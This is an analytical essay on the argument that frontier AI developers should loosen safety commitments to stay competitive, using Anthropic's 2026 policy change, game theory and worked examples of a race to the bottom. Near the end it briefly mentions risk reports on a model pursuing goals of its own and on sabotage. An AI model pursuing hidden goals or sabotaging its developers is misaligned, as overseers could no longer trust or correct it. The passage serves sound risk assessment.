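# The argument for staying in the AI market with weaker safety constraints, and how it can produce a race to the bottom

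## What the argument says and the terms it uses

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped its 2023 promise to stop training and releasing more capable AI models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the decision in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying it had not made sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead."

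Other executives reason similarly. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Both also accept constraints, meaning safeguards, limits on use or conditions for pausing that somewhat reduce their speed or revenue.

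The staying argument is that such a company should loosen its constraints if that is the only way to stay at the frontier, because leaving would do more harm. If it leaves, its customers go to rivals, its researchers find other jobs, and equally powerful models appear anyway, perhaps a little later. If the rivals are less careful, the world ends up with about as much powerful AI, developed with less care. The company also gives up whatever good it could do from the inside, such as safety research on the newest models or influence on legislation.

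That conclusion depends on several factual claims. Rivals must take over most of the departing company's work (the share they take over is the replacement fraction), they must be less careful, and the constraints must put the company at enough of a disadvantage to threaten its position. Anthropic presented the danger as a forecast. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which made the February change, describes a world in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, but says that "this situation has not yet arisen". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the same passage.

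The company's conduct has since moved in the opposite direction from its promises. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A developer can evidently hold back without having promised to, which is one reason to distinguish constraints from promises.

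### Leaving, staying intact, staying with less

People who discuss the argument often fail to distinguish three choices. A developer can exit, which means leaving the frontier by closing down, withdrawing from a line of business, or pausing long enough to fall behind. It can stay and keep its safety constraints, accepting slower releases and the loss of some customers. Or it can stay and weaken those constraints.

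Some invented figures show why staying with weaker constraints should be considered as a separate choice. Suppose the total risk from all developers is 10 if a careful developer leaves, 8 if it stays with weaker constraints, and 6 if it stays with its constraints intact. The exit test is only whether total risk is lower if the developer stays than if it leaves. Staying with weaker constraints passes because 8 is lower than 10, even though keeping the constraints intact would reduce the risk to 6. A developer can therefore show that it should not leave without showing which constraints it should keep.

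Defenders of the staying argument reply that the 6 will not be available for long. They argue that a developer whose constraints impose costs its rivals avoid will earn less and train smaller models, until it has in effect left the frontier without deciding to. Whether they are right depends on how much the constraints cost and how quickly a developer that falls behind becomes irrelevant, and no general argument settles either question.

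Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, list three options that Anthropic faced. It could have kept its promise and paused when safeguards were not ready, which in the company's view meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but invoked an exception already written into it. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. The last two are both ways of staying in the market with weaker constraints, and they differ mainly in how open the company is about doing so. Williams and Freund prefer the more open option. They also point out that Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards for future models but lowered none of the safeguards already in force. The change does loosen Anthropic's constraints, but it would affect risk only later, if those models are developed without the stronger safeguards.

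Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asked himself early on whether to work in AI at all. He answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build it. The exit test is about whether to work in AI, and the choice between keeping constraints and weakening them is about how to build it.

### Safety commitments and what they cost

A safety commitment is a developer's published promise to keep a constraint. The most common form among frontier developers is the if-then commitment, under which stated safeguards must be in place before work continues if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the idea for general readers, with a worked example about weapons.

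The "if" in his example is a tripwire. A model trips it when it could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon with a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's weights (its learned numbers) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model, and in practice should pause as its models come near the tripwire.

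Companies have made promises of this type, some stricter than others. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), compares a dozen company frameworks. At OpenAI's top tier, "Critical", the company must halt further development until safeguards meet a specified standard, while Microsoft's upper tiers call for further review and mitigations.

The developer usually writes the commitment, tests whether its "if" condition has been met, and judges the results. At Anthropic, under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. An outside reviewer checks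 about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but does not rule on whether the outcome was safe. Across the industry, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of compliance and no standardised audits. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act have begun to add legal duties, chiefly about transparency, but when Bengio and colleagues wrote, it was too early to tell what difference these make.

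A company that enforces its own thresholds has a reason not to find that it has crossed one, because crossing sets off expensive duties. Williams and Freund report that this problem was among Anthropic's own grounds for the change. Test results can be unclear enough to let a company avoid such a finding. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases anyway. A developer's main reasons to keep a voluntary promise are the embarrassment of breaking it in public and pressure from staff and customers.

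Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he worried that partial enforcement would put responsible developers at a disadvantage. He proposed an escape clause that would release a developer from its commitments if an actor outside the arrangement came close to building more capable models. A clause like this, which makes a commitment depend on what rivals do, is a competitor clause. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky later led the work on version 3.0.

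Keeping a commitment costs money for security staff, testing, and filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also takes time, which may matter more than money at the frontier. A company earns nothing from a finished model that is waiting for safeguards, while rivals win the customers, and staff who run safety evaluations are not improving the next model. The expense varies enormously with the safeguard. Anthropic says it was able to put its current tier of protections, ASL-3, in place on its own and at reasonable cost. It also cites a report in which the research institute RAND called the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

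People disagree about how much revenue developers have sacrificed. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission at many points. The blogger thezvi quotes this claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and only partly agrees, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

### Absolute and relative standards

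A developer that promises to keep risk acceptable has to specify the standard it is using. Under an absolute standard, the risk it creates must stay below some limit whatever its rivals do. The usual example is Anthropic's policy before February 2026, which by the company's own account aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same." The exception mentioned above qualified this aim.

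Under a relative standard, the developer judges its risk against that of its rivals. An example is what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis in version 3.0, which means arguing that the risk from its own systems is relatively low given the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway.

The absolute and relative standards can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose a developer estimates that its new model, considered alone, would raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by 1 percentage point, and its limit is 0.1 points. Under the absolute standard, it does not release the model. But if a rival already sells a model that gives attackers nearly the same help, the new model would add only 0.05 points, and under a relative standard with the same limit the developer may release it. Both calculations are correct, but the second depends on the rival's product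 and would change if the rival withdrew or fixed it.

Anthropic attached conditions to its use of the relative standard. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and the company commits to saying so when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. These conditions involve more people in the decision and make more of it public, but they do not set an upper limit on the risk.

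### The collective action problem

Anthropic calls the reason for its change a collective action problem, an economics term for a situation in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability and insurance for frontier AI, describes one version. A catastrophe caused by one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, so each developer gains by cutting corners while its competitors bear most of the cost.

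Two small games illustrate the structure. In each, developers A and B simultaneously choose between restraint and racing. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. Payoffs include everything the developer cares about, and higher is better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

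If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Trust does not help, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

The second is the assurance game, in which a lone racer gains less.

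| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, each developer does best by doing what the other does. If the other holds back, restraint is worth 4 and racing 3, and if the other races, racing is worth 2 and restraint 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a race, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. With these payoffs, a developer can sincerely prefer joint restraint and still race because it thinks its rival is only 60 percent likely to hold back.

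The staying argument's claim that "our rivals will race whatever we do" is true in the prisoner's dilemma, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would make it false. In the assurance game, the claim is a prediction that can help make itself true, because a developer that announces it gives its rivals a reason to expect racing and to race in response.

The table that fits frontier AI may depend on how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its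 choice alone. When the danger is intermediate, racing and pacing (slowing so that safety can keep up) are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. When the danger is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

When the danger is low enough, the two firms earn more by both racing than by both pacing, so this case is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. The public might still see a problem with racing, because the firms in the model count their own lost profits but not the harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of that harm.

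There are also more than two real developers, so each can achieve less alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a case where one lab cuts its research share to almost nothing and its rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50 percent to 35. Even with the rivals' cuts, the lab's restraint reduces catastrophe risk by 27 percent as much as a common rule at the same level would.

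## How the argument can move every developer toward the weakest constraints

A developer that holds back alone gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. According to the staying argument, holding back alone can even do harm. This justifies weaker constraints only if five premises are true: that rivals will continue, that they are less careful, that they would take over a departing developer's market share, that keeping strong constraints amounts to leaving, and that one developer's choice does not change what the others choose. Any one of these can be false while the rest are true, and how the conclusion changes depends on which one is false.

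### What the argument assumes

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the policy he helped write, Karnofsky (2026) is confident that rivals would continue. He believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity, though he declines to name them. Fudenberg and Koh also see the fear that a rival will continue as an obstacle to slowing down. That fear could be mistaken. If rivals would slow down too, a pause lowers the risk from every developer, and the argument gives no reason to keep going.

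The argument for staying depends on rivals being less careful than the developer, since they would take over its business if it left. If they are equally careful, total risk is the same whether the developer stays or leaves, and if they are more careful, it should leave. A developer's carefulness consists largely of the constraints it keeps, so each time it loosens them to keep up, it reduces the difference that justified its staying.

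If nobody takes over the departing developer's share and its customers do without, total risk falls by everything the developer was contributing, so only a developer that poses no risk could pass the exit test. Most real cases presumably lie between this and complete replacement, and the arithmetic below depends a lot on how much of the share others take over.

The argument for staying in the market justifies weaker constraints only if keeping strong ones would amount to leaving. Otherwise, the developer could stay and keep its constraints. The premise is plausible for some safeguards. Anthropic's old policy was widely understood to require protection against state-backed attackers once its models reached certain capabilities, and Karnofsky says the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. He saw no way to have the protection ready in time without pausing,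 possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Other safeguards harm a developer's competitiveness much less. Karnofsky credits the same policy with making Anthropic build stronger defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than it otherwise would have, and the company stayed at the frontier while building them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reputation for safety can also bring in customers and staff. A developer therefore needs to make this part of the argument separately for each safeguard.

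The last premise, that a developer's choice leaves its rivals' choices unchanged, seems the weakest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence makes opponents more likely to race. Good practice may spread too. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, although some might have done so anyway. Imitation can also be slow. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's.

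The companies' own policies provide more direct evidence. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that reserves the right to lower its safeguards when a rival does has told that rival that its choice may affect the company's own. If rivals do respond, weakening safeguards also creates extra risk from those who follow, which the exit test omits.

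### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, developers A, B and C each have a third of the market. Their risk levels, meaning the expected harm from each unit of their business on an arbitrary scale, are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C. Total risk, the average weighted by market share, is 0.5.

If A leaves and B and C split its business equally, total risk rises to the average of 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. If A stays at risk level *a*, total risk is (*a* + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, which is below 0.65 whenever *a* is below 0.65. A therefore passes the exit test at its present 0.2, and it would still pass at 0.6, with three times the risk. The highest level at which a developer can pass is its limit. (Strictly, it must stay just under the limit, but the difference does not matter here.)

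Suppose A weakens its constraints to its limit. B now compares itself with A at 0.65 and C at 0.8, so B's limit is 0.725. If B moves there, A's limit goes up again.

| Move | A | B | C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A weakens to its limit | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| B weakens to its limit | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.8 | 0.725 |
| A weakens again | 0.7625 | 0.725 | 0.8 | 0.7625 |
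| B weakens again | 0.7625 | 0.781 | 0.8 | 0.781 |

Each move ends half as far from C as the one before, so A and B both approach 0.8 while C does nothing. A and B pass the exit test at every step, yet total risk ends near 0.8 instead of the 0.65 it would have been if A had left at the start.

That comparison assumes B stays at 0.5 after A leaves. With C as its only rival, B would pass the exit test at any level below 0.8, so it could weaken its constraints almost that far in a single move. The example shows that staying can be worse than leaving, but leaving might not keep total risk at 0.65.

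B has no room to weaken at the start, because its limit is then the average of 0.2 and 0.8, which is where it already stands. It gains room only because A moves first. C fails the test throughout. If C left at the start and the others took over its business, total risk would fall to 0.35. If C applied the test honestly, it would conclude that it should leave or become much safer. The slide can happen only if at least one developer ignores the test or gets the answer wrong.

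One such developer is enough to start this process, even in a careful industry. If all three begin at 0.2, nobody can weaken and still pass. If C then jumps to 0.8, A's limit rises to 0.5. Once A moves there, B's limit rises to 0.65, and the two climb toward 0.8 as before. Williams and colleagues describe the same danger in company policies that judge risk against competitors. They warn that the least responsible company sets the baseline, and that one defector can set off a rapid fall in standards.

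They also describe a slower version, in which each new model is judged only by whether it adds much risk, and many small increases in risk add up without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind has used this kind of relative reasoning. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats the marginal risk of a release as likely low if similarly capable models have few mitigations.

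The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* points out that if ten companies each add 1 percent to the risk in a month, the total increase is 10 percent. A company can also make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. In the worked example, A and B stop at C's level, but small steps have no such stopping point because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are measuring against a world without modern AI or against the riskiest models already available. Only the second baseline rises as developers release more dangerous models.

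### Clauses meant to stop the slide

Some companies have tried to guard against this in their policies. OpenAI's framework, as reproduced by Williams and colleagues, lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

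In the worked example, A could go to 0.79 and still keep its promise to remain more protective than C. The condition about overall risk is much stricter. A's first move raises the total from 0.5 to 0.65, and a company that took the condition seriously would presumably not make that move. Most of the protection therefore depends on what the company itself decides is a meaningful increase.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes clauses that favor stronger constraints. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying development if necessary. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case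 for safety itself or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The matching clause could keep a careful industry from weakening its constraints, but C alone can stop the clause from applying, since its condition is false if even one developer lacks a strong safety case. Anthropic might also lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. Karnofsky describes these clauses as a signal of intentions and says that solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

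### When rivals take over only part of the business

The example so far assumes that B and C would take over all of A's business if A left. More generally, they would take over some fraction *f* of it, the replacement fraction, and the rest would disappear along with its risk. Staying then adds A's own risk, and leaving adds *f* times the average risk of B and C, so A passes only if its risk level is below *f* times that average.

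At *f* = 0.8, A's limit at the start is 0.8 × 0.65, or 0.52. Once A moves to 0.52, B's limit is 0.8 times the average of 0.52 and 0.8, which is 0.528. A's next limit is 0.531. The steps shrink quickly, and both developers stop at about 0.533, well short of C. The table shows how much the outcome depends on *f*. All totals are on a scale where the market before anyone leaves equals 1.

| Replacement fraction | A's limit at the start | Where A and B stop | Total risk at the end | Total risk if A had left at the start |
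|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.585 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.628 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.533 | 0.622 | 0.607 |

In general, A and B stop at 0.8*f*/(2 − *f*), where 0.8 is C's level. If just a tenth of A's business would disappear if A left (*f* = 0.9), they stop at 0.655. The argument can take A and B all the way to C's level only if "someone else will do it" is almost completely true.

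When replacement is incomplete, A can also make B pass the test by weakening its own constraints. At *f* = 0.8, B's limit at the start is 0.4, so B fails at its present 0.5 and should tighten its constraints or leave. After A weakens to 0.52, B passes while still at 0.5. Below a replacement fraction of about 0.77, B fails at 0.5 even after A has weakened as far as the test allows.

A developer that wants to stay has an incentive to believe that *f* is close to 1. It cannot easily check this, because it would have to know what rivals and customers would do in a situation that has not occurred.

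### Overrating one's own care

With complete replacement, the three developers should stop weakening their constraints once they are all at 0.8, because each one's limit is then 0.8 and a developer that went further would fail the test. This holds only if developers estimate risk correctly.

Suppose each developer judges its rivals' risk correctly but underestimates its own by 10 percent. A can raise its risk to 0.889 while believing it is at 0.8. B's rivals now average 0.844, so B aims for that level but reaches 0.938. C, which has not moved until now, also aims for its rivals' average and reaches 1.015. All three are now more dangerous than the worst of them was at the beginning, and each believes it passed the exit test. They go further in the next round, because the test sets no upper limit on risk.

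Incomplete replacement partly protects against such errors, but a large enough error cancels that protection. At *f* = 0.8, a developer that underestimates its own risk by a fifth behaves exactly as if replacement were complete. With a larger error, the argument again sets no limit on how far constraints can weaken. Overestimating the risk from rivals has the same effect as underestimating one's own.

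Errors in this direction seem likely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) observes that neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures hard to predict, so an overconfident company may invest too little in reducing risk. Williams and colleagues give reasons why companies might also underrate their rivals' safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and an outsider who observes a model's behaviour may miss others, such as measures taken before release. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. We can't tell from this how large the errors are, but small ones are enough for the example to hold.

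An absolute standard also gives a developer a reason to underrate its own risk. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure of this kind under Anthropic's old policy, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. If A has an absolute limit of 0.2 and underestimates its risk by 10 percent, its actual risk rises to 0.222 and stays there. Under the exit test, however, A's mistake raises B's limit, and B's mistake then raises A's.

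A developer can also overrate the good it does by staying. Anthropic worries that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. Suppose A's research lowers the risk levels of B and C by 0.05 each, but only while A is at the frontier. A then passes the exit test at any risk level below 0.75, up from 0.65. If the reduction is 0.1 each, the limit rises to 0.85, and A could pass even if it were the most dangerous of the three.

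This may even be the right answer if the benefit is real. But A itself estimates the benefit, and the more good it believes it does, the weaker the constraints it can justify. Askell and colleagues mention an extreme case in a footnote, in which a company might build a system it considers worse than no system at all because it expects the rival's to be worse still.

### Weakening compared with holding

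A developer that passes the exit test still has to choose whether to keep its constraints and lose some business or weaken them to keep that business.

Suppose A can keep its third of the market by weakening to 0.5. Total risk is then (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, or 0.6. If A stays at 0.2 instead, its share falls to *s*, and B and C divide the lost customers equally. Total risk is then 0.2*s* + 0.65(1 − *s*), or 0.65 − 0.45*s*, which is below 0.6 when *s* is above one ninth. A could therefore lose almost two thirds of its business by staying at 0.2, and total risk would still be lower than if it had weakened.

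The break-even point depends on where the customers go. If all of them go to C, holding is better only if A keeps more than a sixth of the market. If all of them go to B, holding is better as long as A keeps any customers, because B's risk level is no higher than A's would have been after weakening. Incomplete replacement also favours holding. At *f* = 0.8, with the remaining customers divided equally, A needs to keep only about 2 percent of the market.

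Losses may also accumulate, as defenders of the staying argument expect. If A lost a quarter of its remaining share every year by holding, it would have about 14 percent of the market after three years and 10.5 percent, just below one ninth, after four. In that case, whether holding is better depends on how quickly the share falls and how soon the dangerous period comes. A developer that expects the most dangerous models within two years has less reason to worry about its share in year five.

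The calculation also leaves out B's response. If A weakens to 0.5, B's limit rises to 0.65, and if B moves there, total risk is 0.65. If B would have stayed at 0.5 had A held, then holding is better, however small A's share becomes. These figures count only the harm from each company's own business, not the benefits of A's research or its influence on legislation, which might shrink faster than its market share if A fell behind.

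### Risks that do not average

Averaging suits harms that grow as more people use a model with weak safeguards. The examples Williams and colleagues give include bad health advice and the mental health problems that people sometimes call "AI psychosis".

Deliberate misuse could work differently. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If he can always find and use C's model, the risk is 0.8 whether A holds at 0.2 or weakens its constraints. This is about the most favourable case for weaker constraints.

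But this holds only if the terrorist knows that C's model will help him, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using A's model alongside it. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A well-known model with newly weakened safeguards might attract someone who had never heard of the more dangerous one.

Each additional AI system that could escape human control may add another chance of disaster. Two models that each have a 1 percent chance of causing one have a combined chance of almost 2 percent if the chances are independent, and Williams and colleagues worry that escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous. But another developer can add very little if the danger is already high. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* imagines developers who each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI system capable of killing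 everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and it has a 10 percent chance of being safe. The probability of catastrophe is 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.28 percent with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points.

When the individual chances are small, however, an additional developer adds nearly its whole risk. If three developers each independently have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the third adds 0.98 percentage points to the total risk. The post's author accepts the commenter's correction and notes that risks may be correlated, since developers use similar technology, which would also make the simple sum wrong.

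A developer that considers catastrophe almost certain therefore has the strongest reason to treat its own contribution as minor. The commenter points out that the calculation ignores any chance of developers coordinating, and adds that the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to defect.

### Where the motive comes from

A passes the exit test by the widest margin at 0.2, so a developer that cared only about the test would have no reason to weaken its constraints. But a developer that is losing customers to rivals because of its constraints will want to know how many of them it can give up. If its rivals are bad enough, it can give up quite a lot of them and still pass.

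Askell and colleagues consider a technological race in which coming first is worth more than coming second. If a company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected position improves and its rivals' positions get worse, so they have a reason to cut their own safety spending to catch up. If every company does this, each ends up in roughly the position it would have had anyway, but with more dangerous systems.

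As in the assurance game, companies may act on what they expect a rival to do. In the worked example, if A expects B to end up near 0.78, A can pass the test at that level immediately, so the slide that took several rounds in the table could happen almost at once.

The motive is stronger for some developers than for others. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better, for instance because they can learn from the leader's research. A company has less reason to cut corners if it has no great need to be first or is already far ahead. Pressure may be greatest on those who are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players chose partly according to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

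Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of safety failures, so the lowest standard in the industry is one that regulators and consumers generally accept. They thought AI companies had weaker incentives of this kind. In the worked example, a legal maximum of 0.5 would force C to improve by 0.3, and A could then weaken its constraints only as far as 0.5 and still pass the exit test.

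## The case for staying in with weaker constraints

In the worked example, A weakens its constraints to keep its customers. Anthropic gives a different reason for its own change. It says it came to think that a promise about one developer's models addressed the wrong quantity.

### The risk from all developers together

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), an April revision with only minor changes, keeps the February version's reasoning. Society's catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so total risk can rise even if one of them keeps a strict promise. If one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued.

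Anthropic admits that this is a forecast, but calls it likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky defends acting early because he thinks a change at the last possible moment would have sent other companies a much worse signal, and that this moment could come fairly soon. A company that rewrites its rules when it has a finished model ready to release would have trouble persuading anyone that it did so on principle.

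The original plan had also counted on help from governments. Anthropic says that in 2023 it already expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to build. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help put them in place. Instead, policy shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and safety made little progress at the federal level in the United States. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the upper tiers of safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

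The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, the company expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation. For models that could automate the work of AI researchers, its plan differs from its recommendation. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no users, even those backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Its own plan includes ambitious research projects on security, logs of all critical development work, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. This is a weaker constraint because it requires research on stopping state-backed thieves, but doesn't require the company to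 be able to stop them before it proceeds.

Kaplan made the case more bluntly in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models and denying that the company was making a U-turn. The claim that stopping wouldn't help anyone goes further than the written policy, which says only that a lone pause could make the world less safe. It also holds only if competitors would replace almost everything Anthropic stopped doing, because otherwise a pause would remove some risk. In support of Kaplan's denial, Anthropic can cite its April clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but outsiders can no longer point to a promise that requires it to.

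### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky's reasons only partly match the official ones. He wanted the change mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. He does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he does not think that today's systems pose a high risk of catastrophe or that the lack of regulation was recent news.

He wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can for each unit of cost to the business, though he says this is not because he values business goals for their own sake. If a policy demands expensive measures that add little safety, he expects that careful employees will waste time on compliance, others will follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose, and people in general will turn against safety work. A company that makes a promise years ahead also has to guess which measures will matter.

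Karnofsky gives security as an example. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard led the company to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make it harder for a thief to copy the very large files that hold a model's weights. He considers this a fairly good bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it meant protecting the weights even from technically sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to them, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025, the month it brought the ASL-3 safeguards into force, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. The amendment supports his view that the company had promised something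 it could not easily deliver, but it also shows that the company could narrow the old promise when it had to.

A goal that nobody expects to reach may not motivate anyone. According to Karnofsky, the work on ASL-3 had an urgency that disappeared when Anthropic turned to the next tier, ASL-4. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record.

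The new policy therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. The company will publicly grade its progress but has not promised to delay a model if it misses a goal. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are modest achievements, so they are weak evidence that the Roadmap can make the company do something difficult. Karnofsky calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will have as much force as the old commitments. He is fairly optimistic because he thinks public embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews are still strong incentives.

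#### The temptation to stay below a threshold

Karnofsky felt pressure to underrate risk because finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. He expected a pause to badly damage the company and do the public little good.

Anthropic's thresholds left a lot of room for judgement. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing this threshold would have required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, but the company published a report on sabotage risk anyway, so the decision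 had little practical effect. At the next threshold, equally subjective assessments could have decided whether the company had to stop.

Version 3.0 removes much of this pressure, because a risk report is supposed to describe the risk, whatever it is. Employees can report that a model is dangerous without triggering a pause. The disadvantage is that executives can read the warning and proceed with the model anyway.

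#### The gap between "not shown safe" and "shown dangerous"

Karnofsky's strongest argument against a promised pause is about evidence. In 2023 he worked on the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's proposal included a competitor clause, and a developer that used it had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The clause assumed there would be a recognisable moment when a company could say so and expect governments to respond.

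He now thinks that assumption was mistaken, and he cites Anthropic's experience with biology as his example. More than nine months after the company introduced its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials are also slow, and Anthropic says more powerful models are available by the time a trial finishes.

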